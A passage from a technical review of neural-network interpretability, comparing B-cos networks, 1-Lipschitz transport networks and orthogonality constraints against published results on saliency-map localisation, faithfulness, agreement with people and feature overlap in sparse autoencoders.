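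They justify this with a short proof about batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer takes one neuron's outputs on a batch of examples, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale α and shift β. Let the outputs of a unit-norm B-cos neuron be y₁, y₂ and so on, with mean m and standard deviation s. The layer turns each yᵢ into

α(yᵢ − m)/s + β.

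Now multiply the neuron's weights by any positive number γ and do not normalise them. The cosine depends only on direction, so it stays the same, and each output becomes γyᵢ. The mean becomes γm and the standard deviation γs. The result is

α(γyᵢ − γm)/(γs) + β = α(yᵢ − m)/s + β.

For example, outputs of 1, 2 and 3 and outputs of 10, 20 and 30 both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22 before α and β apply. The dynamic linear summary includes the division by the standard deviation, so γ cancels there too. When batch normalisation follows a layer, the length of the layer's weight vectors can't affect the predictions or the maps. It can still affect training, because a gradient step changes the direction of a longer vector less.

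The proof also undermines the original argument for alignment in such networks, because α can enlarge a neuron's capped output before it reaches the next layer. Böhle and colleagues removed all batch normalisation from their 2022 networks, so the cancellation does not apply to those. But according to Arya and colleagues, a later version of B-cos networks brought normalisation layers back, so the unit norms cannot have improved the explanations there.

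The same algebra applies to conventional networks. In an ordinary ResNet-18, batch normalisation follows every convolution, so dividing each filter by its norm and adjusting the stored averages to match would give unit-norm weights everywhere except in the final classifier. The network's predictions and maps would not change, and the maps would still score about 21 per cent in the pointing game. In this architecture, unit norms are neither necessary nor sufficient for clear maps.

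Batch normalisation cancels only the lengths of the rows. It leaves the angles between them unchanged, so the proof has no bearing on orthogonality.

Changing B did affect the scores. Arya and colleagues fine-tuned several convolutional networks with different values of B, always with unnormalised weights. The table gives localisation in per cent. The last column is for B-cos networks with unit-norm weights, trained from scratch.

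| Network | Conventional | B = 1 | B = 1.25 | B = 1.5 | B = 2 | Unit-norm B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.2 | 33.8 | 68.1 | 84.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.8 | 45.8 | 86.4 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.2 | 30.4 | 77.0 | 87.0 | 91.2 | 92.3 |

Most of the improvement came between B = 1 and B = 1.5, while each network's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. These are single runs, but the differences are far larger than the few tenths of a point of variation that Arya and colleagues report for the runs they repeated. The B = 1 results also show that exact summaries don't guarantee clear maps. Those networks had no biases, so their summaries should have been as exact as the others, yet their maps were much worse.

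Localisation also depended on factors other than B. A ResNet-18 with B = 2 that kept its biases scored only 46.8 per cent. Arya and colleagues also use a form of batch normalisation that does not subtract the mean. Restoring the subtraction cut localisation from 86.8 to 28.8 per cent and lowered accuracy by half a point. Subtracting a mean has the same effect as adding a bias, which may explain the drop. But biases hardly mattered in ResNet-50, where localisation was 92.6 per cent with them and 92.7 without. It is unclear why the two networks differ.

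Arya and colleagues refer to one direct comparison of normalised and unnormalised weights, on six vision transformers. It reports only ImageNet accuracy:

| Model | Unnormalised | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| ViT-S | 75.2% | 76.0% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 76.9% |
| ViT with convolutional stem, Ti | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| ViT with convolutional stem, S | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| ViT with convolutional stem, B | 76.7% | 78.3% |

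Normalised weights did better in five of the six models, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Row normalisation can evidently help training, as it does in some language models. But the comparison includes no localisation scores for normalised weights, so it cannot show whether normalisation helps explanations.

Transformers would be a good place for that test. The standard design normalises before a block of layers, not after each layer, so the proof does not cover every layer and weight lengths can matter. Arya and colleagues found that localisation in transformers with unnormalised weights was about as good as in B-cos transformers with unit norms. Across all architectures, the gain over conventional networks was between 33 and 71 percentage points. This suggests that clear maps do not need a norm bound even where lengths have an effect. The evidence is indirect, though, because the two sets of transformers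 also differed in their pre-training.

In a network without normalisation layers, like those of 2022, training could lengthen the weights instead of aligning them, so unit norms might be necessary for the cosine to work. Testing this would require such a network with B = 2 and unrestricted weights, which neither paper includes in its main experiments.

Converted networks were more accurate than the originals in five of twelve cases, but they had trained for twice as long. When Arya and colleagues gave the conventional networks the same extra training, the converted ones were more accurate in two cases and less accurate in ten, by at most 2.8 points.

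### Language models

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT and two related language models, all small by current standards, into classifiers for news topics, film reviews and hate speech. They removed all bias terms, dropped the activation function in the final part of the network and set B to 1.5. Each token's score is its contribution in the dynamic linear summary.

The two main tests were comprehensiveness and the sequence pointing game. Comprehensiveness measures how far the predicted probability falls when the highest-scoring tokens are masked. The sequence pointing game joins texts of different classes and measures the share of positive attribution assigned to the right one; an uninformative method would score 50 per cent. On BERT, the built-in explanations beat the best existing method on comprehensiveness by 14.6 points on average. They also scored highest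 in the pointing game on news and hate speech, but on film reviews they scored 70.3 per cent, against 71.3 for Shapley value sampling, which estimates each token's effect by removing tokens in many combinations.

Five annotators rated explanations of 50 examples on a scale of 1 to 5. They found the B-cos explanations easier to understand and closer to their own reasoning than explanations from three other methods, and both differences were statistically significant. Accuracy fell by about 1 point on news, about 2 points on hate speech and 4.2 points on film reviews.

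An ablation on the hate-speech data shows that B explains less here than it did for images:

| BERT model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, same type of explanation | 80.8 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| B-cos with B = 1 | 78.1 | 57.2 | 70.2 |
| B-cos with B = 1.5 | 78.6 | 59.7 | 77.6 |

Most of the gain in comprehensiveness appeared at B = 1, where the cosine has no effect, so it must come from the other changes, such as removing biases and changing the loss. The gain in the pointing game came entirely from raising B. Comprehensiveness is measured by masking tokens, which creates unnatural text that may affect one network more than another, so the pointing game is probably the better measure of whether attributions highlight the right parts of the input.

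Raising B further did not help. In a separate series of runs, comprehensiveness peaked at 59.6 with B = 1.5 and fell to 27.1 with B = 2.5, while accuracy fell from 78.1 to 73.6 per cent. The explanations also became sparser, until most tokens scored near zero.

Wang and colleagues then measured the cosine between weights and inputs in every converted layer on 100 hate-speech examples. Alignment was generally higher at B = 1.5 and B = 2.5 than at B = 1 or in the conventional model. At B = 2.5, the best-aligned pairs were more closely aligned than in any other model, but some pairs were aligned very poorly. Wang and colleagues suggest that some weights become so specialised for certain patterns that they match other inputs badly.

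This complicates the claim that raising B makes explanations clearer by aligning the weights with the input. The formula for W̃(z) multiplies each row by a power of its cosine, so poorly matched neurons contribute less to the explanation whether or not training has aligned the others. Some of the clarity may come from this filtering, since maps can look clear just because they are sparse. The fall in comprehensiveness suggests that at high B the maps omit tokens the network uses.

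A high B can also make the network itself worse. Among test examples that contained the word "black", 49 per cent were labelled "toxic". The conventional model predicted that label for 53 per cent of them, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 for 57 per cent, and the B-cos model with B = 2.5 for 74 per cent. The explanations made the problem visible because they assigned most of the attribution to "black".

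### Graph networks

*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) applies the design to graph networks, which take in nodes and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. At each layer, a node adds up its neighbours' vectors and passes the total through a small network. The paper replaces these small networks with B-cos layers. If every neighbour's vector is a matrix times the original input, so is their sum, and by induction the whole network still has an exact summary. The proof requires sums, so it does not cover networks that take the maximum over neighbours.

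Three of their datasets come with a known correct explanation, such as the ring of atoms that determines a molecule's class. Groß and colleagues selected as many top-scoring nodes as the correct set contains, and divided the number of nodes in both sets by the number in either. With B = 2, the results were:

| Dataset | B-cos | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic graphs with a planted motif | 0.84 | 0.57 |
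| Molecules with a planted ring | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Predictions lost more accuracy on real molecules. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.72 for predicting activity against lung cancer cells and from 0.79 to 0.73 for predicting HIV inhibition. On the digit graphs, it rose from 0.86 to 0.93.

Groß and colleagues also varied B from 1 to 3, with every layer defined to have unit-norm weights. On the datasets with known explanations, the probability that a relevant node outranked an irrelevant one rose steadily with B, to about 95 per cent at B = 2 and nearly 100 per cent at B = 3. This agrees with the image results, but B = 1 is a weak baseline because the networks then lack the cosine factor and are effectively linear. They classified poorly on three of the four datasets tested, so some of the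 improvement in the explanations may reflect a better classifier.

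## Does limiting how fast a network's output can change give clearer saliency maps?

Other researchers limited how far each layer can stretch its input, so that a small change to an image causes only a small change in the output. Unlike B-cos networks, these networks keep the ordinary dot product. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) trained such networks with a loss taken from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. The networks' gradient maps were more stable than those of ordinary networks and agreed better with what people consider important in an image. But the loss was different too, and a simple scaling argument shows that the constraint alone can't produce clear maps.

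### From one layer to the whole network

A function f is 1-Lipschitz if

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖ for every pair of inputs x and z.

Suppose the largest singular value of every layer's weight matrix W is at most 1. When a layer receives two inputs x and z, the biases cancel, so its outputs before the ReLU differ by W(x − z), which is no longer than x − z. The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the difference doesn't grow at any layer. The network is therefore 1-Lipschitz, meaning that two outputs are never further apart than their inputs, and wherever it has a gradient, the gradient's norm is at most 1. If the largest singular value were 2 in each of ten layers, this argument would allow the difference to grow by a factor of up to 1,024.

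For a convolution, the bound has to hold for the full matrix, not just the flattened kernel. In *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020), Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues divide the kernel by its largest singular value and then by a correction factor, about 2.9 for 3 × 3 filters on a 28 × 28 image. They acknowledge that this factor does not give a strict upper bound, so networks that use it may be only approximately 1-Lipschitz.

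The bound limits the gradient's length but sets no minimum, so the gradient can shrink as it passes back through the layers. If each of ten layers shortens it to 80 per cent of its length, only about 11 per cent remains at the pixels. In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) treat this shrinkage as a key obstacle to building good Lipschitz networks and use orthogonal convolutions to prevent it.

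The backward pass multiplies a gradient by Wᵀ, which preserves the length of every gradient exactly when WWᵀ = I. This requires W to have orthonormal rows, whereas Bort's reconstruction requires orthonormal columns. A tall layer can therefore have all its singular values equal to 1 and still lose part of a gradient.

ReLUs also delete parts of the gradient, so Serrurier and colleagues replace them with GroupSort2, which sorts activations in pairs (for example, (3, −1) becomes (−1, 3)). Because GroupSort2 only reorders numbers, it preserves the length of the activation vector in the forward pass and of the gradient in the backward pass.

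### Equal scores, different maps

A small example shows how an accurate classifier can have a misleading gradient. Suppose that images have two pixels, that class A consists of (0, 0) and (0, 1), and that class B consists of (4, 0) and (4, 1). Only the first pixel distinguishes the classes. Here are two possible classifiers, where a positive score means B:

f(x) = x₁ − 2

g(x) = x₁ − 2 + 3 sin(2πx₂)

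Both f and g give −2 to the A images and 2 to the B images, so a loss that depends only on these scores is the same for both. The gradient of f is (1, 0), which is zero for the irrelevant pixel. The gradient of g is about (1, 18.8) at all four images, so its saliency map highlights the irrelevant pixel. Lowering the second pixel of (4, 1) by about 0.12 is also enough to change g's answer to A, while f's answer changes only if the first pixel falls by 2.

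Serrurier and colleagues give a similar explanation for the noisy maps of ordinary networks. They argue that these networks' decision boundaries pass very close to many images in meaningless directions, and that the gradient points in those directions.

A 1-Lipschitz network can have the same saliency map as g, apart from overall brightness. The gradient of g never has a norm above 18.9, so g/18.9 is 1-Lipschitz, and dividing by a constant leaves every classification unchanged. Any network whose output has a finite maximum rate of change can be made 1-Lipschitz in the same way. This is consistent with *Pay attention to your loss* (2021), which concludes that restricting networks to be 1-Lipschitz does not limit what they can classify.

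The gap between the classes does change. The scores of f differ by 4 between A and B, but those of g/18.9 differ by only about 0.21. If the network is 1-Lipschitz and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, training will favour f. The constraint can improve the map only when combined with this kind of loss.

### The transport loss

For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, Serrurier and colleagues minimise

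E₋[f(x)] − E₊[f(x)] + λ E[max(0, m − y f(x))],

where E₊ and E₋ are averages over the two classes and E is the average over all the data.

The first two terms push the classes' average scores apart. For 1-Lipschitz functions, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance needed to move one class's distribution onto the other's. The transport plan is the set of moves that achieves this minimum. In the example, it moves (4, 0) to (0, 0) and (4, 1) to (0, 1), each over a distance of 4, and f achieves a gap of exactly 4.

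The last term penalises any image whose score isn't on the correct side of zero by at least the margin m, and λ sets the term's weight. Serrurier and colleagues added it in 2020 because the transport terms alone classified poorly, even on two interleaved crescents of points. Those terms separated the average scores, but the scores of individual points still overlapped.

The 2022 paper proves two propositions about a function f\* that minimises this loss exactly:

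- The transport plan sends x to x − t∇f\*(x) for some number t, which is positive for one class and negative for the other.
- If the classes are separable, the point x − f\*(x)∇f\*(x) lies on the decision boundary.

The first proposition holds because f\* can't change by more than the distance between any two points. Between x and its partner, f\* changes by exactly that distance, so it must change at the maximum rate along the whole straight line between them. Its gradient there therefore has norm 1 and points along the line. In the second proposition, the boundary point is at a distance of |f\*(x)| from x. No boundary point can be nearer, because f\* would then have to change by |f\*(x)| over a shorter distance.

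For the image (4, 1), the score is 2 and the gradient is (1, 0). Moving 2 units against the gradient reaches the boundary at (2, 1), and moving 4 units reaches the image's partner, (0, 1). The smallest change that fools the classifier is therefore a step towards a real image of the other class. Serrurier and colleagues call such a change a counterfactual explanation because it shows what would have to be different for the network to decide otherwise.

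The stated condition for the second proposition appears to be too weak. It requires m to be less than 2ε, where ε is the smallest distance between the classes. In the example ε = 4, so m = 6 should be allowed. But with that margin, the function x₁ + 1 is optimal, with the same loss as x₁ − 2, yet it misclassifies both A images by giving them a score of 1. The 2020 paper more safely requires the classes to be more than twice the margin apart, which here means a margin below 2.

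More importantly, a trained network is not f\*. With separable classes f\* would make no errors, but the real networks make many. The proofs also cover two classes, while the ImageNet network has 1,000 and uses a modified loss with λ = 500. A large λ also allows the transport plan to give much more weight to the closest pairs of images, so the gradient could point towards an unusual borderline case instead of a typical member of the other class.

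### Explanation scores and accuracy

Serrurier and colleagues compared their transport networks with ordinary ones on four datasets: FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), CelebA (photographs of faces), photographs of cats and dogs, and ImageNet. They used VGG-type networks for the first two and ResNet50 for the others.

To measure fidelity, they replaced random sets of regions, each set covering 20 per cent of an image, with noise or zeros. They then correlated the total importance that the saliency map gives each set with the resulting fall in the class score. They measured instability as 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps of an image and of slightly altered copies. The table gives results for plain gradient maps, with the ordinary network first and the transport network second. The CelebA results are for detecting moustaches.

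| Dataset | Fidelity with noise (higher is better) | Fidelity with zeros (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | −0.001 → 0.156 | 0.034 → 0.246 | 0.91 → 0.59 |
| CelebA | 0.052 → 0.244 | 0.082 → 0.325 | 0.77 → 0.51 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.080 → 0.091 | 0.079 → 0.121 | 0.69 → 0.58 |
| ImageNet | 0.004 → 0.240 | 0.049 → 0.147 | 0.74 → 0.60 |

Every score improved, and on each dataset the transport network's plain gradients had higher fidelity than any of the five methods tested on the ordinary network. But most of the correlations are still weak, and the gain on cats and dogs with noise is tiny. Fidelity is also a poor measure of whether a network has learned anything sensible. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) found in *How Good is your Explanation?* that fidelity hardly changed when they added noise to up to 30 per cent of a network's layers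 or trained the network with up to 30 per cent of the labels wrong.

Results on the deletion and insertion metrics were less favourable. Serrurier and colleagues ranked six saliency methods within each network on FashionMNIST and CelebA. Plain gradients ranked higher in the transport network than in the other network in two of the four comparisons and lower in one. In the fourth, CelebA insertion, they ranked last in both networks.

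The transport network matched the ordinary one on FashionMNIST, at about 88.5 per cent accuracy, but only after a change to the loss. The 2020 version had reached 72.2 per cent. On cats and dogs, the transport network scored 96 per cent and the ordinary one 98. On ImageNet, the transport network scored 67 per cent and the ordinary one 75, and doubling the transport network's parameters raised its score to 70. The transport network took three to six times as long to train.

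Accuracy on CelebA is harder to summarise because many of its labels are rare. Averaged over 22 labels, the transport network found 82 per cent of the positive cases, compared with 76 per cent for the ordinary network, but it correctly rejected only 81 per cent of the negative ones, compared with 94 per cent. For moustaches, the label used in the table of explanation scores, it detected a moustache on 24 per cent of faces without one. The ordinary network did so on only 1 per cent, but it missed more than half of the real moustaches. The transport network, which had the better explanation scores, was therefore wrong much more often overall.

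### Agreement with people

The most striking result comes from ClickMe, a collection of maps in which people marked the parts of ImageNet photographs that matter for recognising the object. Serrurier and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between these maps and each network's gradient map, then divided it by the agreement between people. They compared their networks with more than 100 others, including these:

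| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Transport ResNet50, larger version | 70.0% | 0.57 |
| Transport ResNet50 | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| ResNet50 trained to match human maps | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| VGG16 | 71.3% | 0.35 |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| Swin, a vision transformer | 85.2% | 0.03 |

The transport networks were more closely aligned with people than any other network tested, including one trained specifically for that alignment. Low accuracy doesn't explain this, since the larger transport network was both more accurate and better aligned than the smaller one.

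Some of the advantage may come from smoothness. People mark broad areas, so a speckled map will correlate poorly with theirs even if it is centred on the right object. Blurring the ordinary networks' maps before the comparison would show how much of the gap remains. Agreement with people also doesn't establish that a map is faithful to the network. If a network relies on a background texture that no person would mark, a faithful map should disagree with people.

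### Counterfactual images

Serrurier and colleagues make counterfactual images by computing x − t f(x)∇f(x) with t above 1, which moves an image x against the gradient by a multiple of its score f(x). On CelebA, closed mouths open and open mouths close at t = 10, and moustaches appear or disappear with t between 5 and 20. Pictures of clothes also change in recognisable ways, while pictures of cats and dogs change mainly in eye colour and nose size.

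The first proposition predicts this, since a random direction would only add noise. But the evidence consists of selected pictures, and Serrurier and colleagues do not measure how often people recognise the new class. On ImageNet the method does not produce meaningful counterfactuals, which they attribute to the difficulty of defining a transport plan for every pair of 1,000 classes. The ImageNet maps still agreed well with people, so the transport explanation may not fully account for that agreement.

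### The constraint, the loss, or robustness?

The transport networks differed from the ordinary ones in having orthogonal layers, GroupSort2 instead of ReLU, no standard batch normalisation, and a new loss. None of the explanation tests varies these differences one at a time. The paper's ablation on FashionMNIST compares two versions of the loss, but only on accuracy.

The 2020 paper comes closer. There, Serrurier and colleagues trained networks to detect eyeglasses in CelebA photographs, with the same architecture apart from the constraint and activation functions. Three of them had gradient-preserving layers and differed in their loss. They then altered each image just enough to change the network's answer:

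| Network | Accuracy | Appearance of the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no constraint | 98.0% | barely visible |
| Constraint with cross-entropy | 94.5% | visible, hard to interpret |
| Constraint with the margin term only | 97.2% | visible, hard to interpret |
| Constraint with transport and margin terms | 96.1% | concentrated around the eyes and nose |

Only the full loss produced changes that looked like adding or removing glasses. This suggests that the transport terms matter, but Serrurier and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not score saliency maps.

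Fel and colleagues provide some evidence that the constraint helps. They divided CIFAR-10 into five parts and trained five networks, each with a different part left out. They checked whether two networks' explanations of an image were similar when both networks were right and different when only one was. A score of 1 means the explanations separate these cases perfectly, and 0 means not at all. For plain gradients, the score was 0.15 with ResNet-18 and 0.81 with 1-Lipschitz networks. The 1-Lipschitz networks scored higher on six of the seven explanation methods, but lower on Grad-CAM++, where the score fell from 0.49 to 0.24.

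However, their 1-Lipschitz network had only three convolutional layers, far fewer than ResNet-18, and a small network might give more consistent maps even without a constraint. They do not state which loss they used. Both kinds of network reached about 78 per cent accuracy, well below that of the B-cos networks that Böhle and colleagues trained on the same dataset.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the transport loss is unique. Cross-entropy has a temperature τ that multiplies the scores before the loss is computed. *Pay attention to your loss* shows that for small τ, the loss on one image is approximately

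log 2 − τ y f(x)/2.

If the two classes are equally common, minimising this average maximises the gap between their average scores, as the transport terms do. A 1-Lipschitz network trained with ordinary cross-entropy and a low τ should therefore get much of the same benefit. With a high τ, even a small gap gives a low loss, so a function like g/18.9 becomes acceptable.

The temperature τ also helps explain the lower accuracy. *LipSSD* (2026), which builds a Lipschitz-constrained object detector, notes that a higher τ improves accuracy but reduces robustness. *LiST* (2026) reports that a 1-Lipschitz network was much less accurate than one whose output could change 32 times as fast. This is consistent with the claim that 1-Lipschitz networks can classify equally well, because dividing the second network's output by 32 would make it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. The difficulty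 is finding such a function with a given loss. Measuring saliency maps at several values of τ, with the architecture and constraint fixed, would directly test what makes them clear. Neither 2026 paper is about saliency maps, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) restates earlier findings about transport networks.

Robustness is another possible cause, but the evidence conflicts. In the BlockMNIST dataset, each image contains a digit and a meaningless block. Of the top 20 per cent of pixels in the gradient map, 47.5 per cent fell in the meaningless block for a standard network, compared with 16.8 per cent for a transport network and 16.7 per cent for one given adversarial training, which trains on deliberately altered images. Robustness was therefore enough in that test, without any constraint. On ClickMe, however, adversarial training left ResNet50's agreement with people at 0.33.

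### Weight norms and the stability of explanations

A 1-Lipschitz constraint limits how long a gradient can be, but not how abruptly it can change direction. The function |x| is 1-Lipschitz, yet its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. For a gradient map to be stable, the network's output must have low curvature. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) used this curvature to derive a limit on how far a gradient map can change.

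Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, connect curvature to the size of the weights. They use the Frobenius norm ‖W‖, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries in a matrix. For two fully connected layers with Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose sharpness is β, their theorem limits the curvature to

(β/4) ‖W₁‖² ‖W₂‖ (1 + ‖W₂‖).

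The gradient can then change by at most this amount times the length of the path from the original image to the altered one. Halving all the weights makes this limit more than eight times smaller but makes the corresponding limit on the gradient itself only four times smaller, so the possible change falls even relative to the size of the saliency map.

But this result favours a small total weight norm, which neither unit-norm rows nor orthogonality provides. A layer with 1,000 unit-norm rows has ‖W‖² = 1,000, whatever the angles between them. Bort also increases singular values below 1, which weight decay would shrink, so it could weaken this guarantee.

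Dombrowski and colleagues tested weight decay on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to the test images and correlating the gradient maps from before and after. Stronger weight decay made the maps more similar. Accuracy held up for coefficients from 0.00005 to 0.005 but fell sharply above 0.01. When they combined weight decay with Softplus and a direct penalty on curvature, the average correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for gradient maps and from 0.78 to 0.94 for guided backpropagation maps.

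Weight size alone can't fully explain why saliency maps become more stable in ReLU networks. In a ReLU network without biases, halving every weight matrix multiplies the gradient by a constant, which doesn't change the correlation between two maps. When weight decay makes these maps more stable, it must do so by leading training to a function that differs by more than scale, as the 1-Lipschitz constraint does when the loss favours a wide gap between classes.

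## Does orthogonality keep the effects of different features apart?

Researchers also use orthogonality to keep the parts of a model from overlapping, so that they can examine or change one part without disturbing the others. This works well when a model has only a few components. But language models seem to have far more features than dimensions, so their feature directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Penalties that reduce the overlap have made features easier to change, but there is less evidence that they make features easier to understand.

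### Additive networks

The additive models of Yang and colleagues predict a quantity y from a list of inputs x by

g(E[y]) = μ + h₁(w₁ · x) + … + h_k(w_k · x).

Each direction w_j combines the inputs into a single number, and a small network learns the curve h_j that turns this number into a contribution to the prediction. The constant μ is the overall mean, and g is a fixed function that adapts the formula to different kinds of output, such as probabilities. A reader can plot each curve to see how its combination of inputs raises or lowers the prediction.

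The plots can be misleading when two directions are similar. Suppose y = sin(x₁) and both components of a model point along x₁. The model could learn the curves sin(z) and 0, or sin(z) + 5z and −5z. The predictions are the same, but the second pair of plots shows two large opposing effects that don't exist. If the directions are close but not identical, the predictions differ only slightly, and it may be impossible to tell from noisy data which version is right. Requiring the directions to be orthonormal rules out such near-duplicates.

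They do less for the theory. A model is identifiable if only one set of directions and curves gives its predictions. An earlier theorem, which Yang and colleagues build on, already guarantees this for directions that merely have full rank, provided that at most one curve is quadratic, at most one is linear, and any linear curve's direction is at right angles to the others. Yang and colleagues prove that orthonormal directions allow several quadratic curves, as long as their coefficients differ. If the coefficients are equal, the model has the same rotation problem as Bort, because

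x₁² + x₂² = ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

Orthogonal directions don't make the components statistically independent, and Yang and colleagues regard independence as necessary for clear attribution. In their simulations, every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.5, so although the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, the numbers they produce, x₁ and x₂, tend to rise and fall together.

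The simulations had ten inputs and noise with a variance of 1, so even a perfect model would have a mean squared error of about 1. Yang and colleagues compared their network with a version that lacked both the orthogonality constraint and a penalty that keeps the curves smooth. With 10,000 examples, the average test errors over ten runs were:

| True relationship | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
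| Four curves, orthogonal directions | 1.004 | 1.005 |
| Three curves, nearly orthogonal directions | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| Exponential of a function of products | 1.003 | 1.009 |
| Power of a product, times a square root | 1.030 | 1.035 |
| Linear term plus a ratio of sums | 1.010 | 1.001 |
| Sine times an exponential | 1.027 | 1.003 |

In the first case, the unconstrained network split one sine curve between two similar components, while the constrained network recovered all four curves and their directions. In the third, the constrained network found quadratic curves along roughly x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. A reader can recognise these as a product, since (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂. These results are from plots of single runs, and the smoothness penalty may partly explain them.

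In the last case, the sine depends on −x₁ + 2x₃ + x₄ and the exponential on x₂ + x₃ − x₄. The cosine between these directions is 0.24, so the constrained network can't use both. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that exact orthogonality might be too restrictive for high accuracy, and suggest near-orthogonality instead. But orthogonality may not be the only reason for the larger errors, because the constrained network also did slightly worse in the fifth case, where the relevant sums are already orthogonal.

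They also trained the network to predict whether the lender LendingClub had approved each of about seven million loan applications. It learned roughly one curve for each of the six features. The risk score accounted for 45.2 per cent of the total importance and length of employment for 21.9 per cent. A separate sparsity penalty encourages each direction to use few inputs, and orthogonality stops two single-input directions from using the same input. An ordinary neural network predicted best and logistic regression worst, with the constrained network in between.

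### Giving concepts separate axes

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) use orthogonality to give chosen concepts their own axes inside an image classifier. Their method replaces a batch normalisation layer with one that whitens the activations, which removes correlation between the axes, and then multiplies them by an orthogonal matrix Q. The activations stay white after this rotation because their covariance is QIQᵀ = I.

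Meaningful directions and any rotation of them satisfy an orthogonality constraint equally well, so Chen and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the rotation, Q. Training adjusts Q until pictures of beds, for instance, strongly activate one axis and pictures of lamps another. The labels determine what each axis represents, while whitening and orthogonality keep the axes uncorrelated.

However, real concepts are often correlated. If beds and lamps usually appear in the same photographs, accurate detectors for the two would be correlated as well. Whitened axes can't be correlated, so at least one of the two axes must measure something other than the presence of its concept.

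In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024) learn concepts without labels. Their network turns the features of a trained ResNet50 into 64 or 256 concept activations, and a linear layer predicts the class from these. A penalty pushes the filters that produce the concepts towards orthogonality, to make the concepts more varied and less redundant. An image generator shows what a concept means by redrawing a picture with that concept's activation increased.

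To check whether each concept changed pictures consistently, Parekh and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish pictures with the concept turned up from pictures with it removed. On photographs of birds, the classifier was right 85 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 per cent for an earlier concept network. That network also lacked the pretrained generator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the orthogonality penalty. The penalty didn't always separate features that people would separate. On photographs of faces, turning up one concept increased both squinting and the beard. This can happen because two filters can be at right angles even if each responds to a mixture of features.

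### More features than dimensions

An additive network with orthogonal directions can have no more components than inputs. Superposition is the hypothesis that language models represent more features than their activation space has dimensions, each as a direction in that space. Some of these directions must then overlap, but the overlap does little harm if only a few features are active at a time.

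The Welch bound gives the least overlap possible. For N unit vectors in n dimensions, with N greater than n, the mean squared cosine between different vectors is at least

(N − n) / (n(N − 1)).

To see why, let D be the matrix whose columns are the N vectors. Each column has norm 1, so the squares of D's singular values add up to N. At most n singular values are nonzero, so their fourth powers add up to at least n(N/n)² = N²/n. The sum of the fourth powers equals the sum of the squared entries of DᵀD. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of other entries, N(N − 1), gives the bound.

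For three unit vectors in a plane, the minimum is 1/4. Vectors 120 degrees apart reach it, since every pair has a cosine of −0.5. These are the directions of the three neurons in Massart's example of a layer with orthonormal columns and rows of equal length.

The minimum is much smaller in a language model. The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, have 2,304 dimensions, and researchers have trained sparse autoencoders with 65,536 features on them. The mean squared cosine between features must be at least 0.00042, which corresponds to a typical angle of 88.8 degrees. Random directions would average 1/2,304, or 0.00043, which is within 4 per cent of the minimum. An orthogonality penalty can therefore do little better than random directions on average, but it is useful for separating features that training has pulled together.

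Even tiny overlaps between feature directions matter if enough features are active. Suppose an observer estimates a feature's strength by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation. If 19 other features are active at strength 1 with random signs, they add a typical error of about 0.09. If all the others were active, the error would be about 5.2, far larger than the feature's own strength.

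### A penalty on all pairs of features

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf tested whether reducing overlap lets people change one feature of a language model without side effects. They inserted a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Its encoder computes the strength of each feature, and the columns of its decoder D are the feature directions. At each token, the autoencoder keeps the 20 strongest features and replaces the model's activation with their weighted sum, so all the information has to pass through the features.

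They first fine-tuned the autoencoder on mathematical word problems, adding this penalty to the reconstruction loss:

λ × the sum of (f_j · f_k)² over all pairs of different features.

Here f_j is the direction of feature j. Unlike Bort's penalty, this one leaves out the diagonal of DᵀD, so it doesn't push the vectors towards norm 1. Each training step used only 1,024 randomly chosen features to save computation. Miller and colleagues then froze D and fine-tuned the language model and the rest of the autoencoder. They repeated the process with λ at 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

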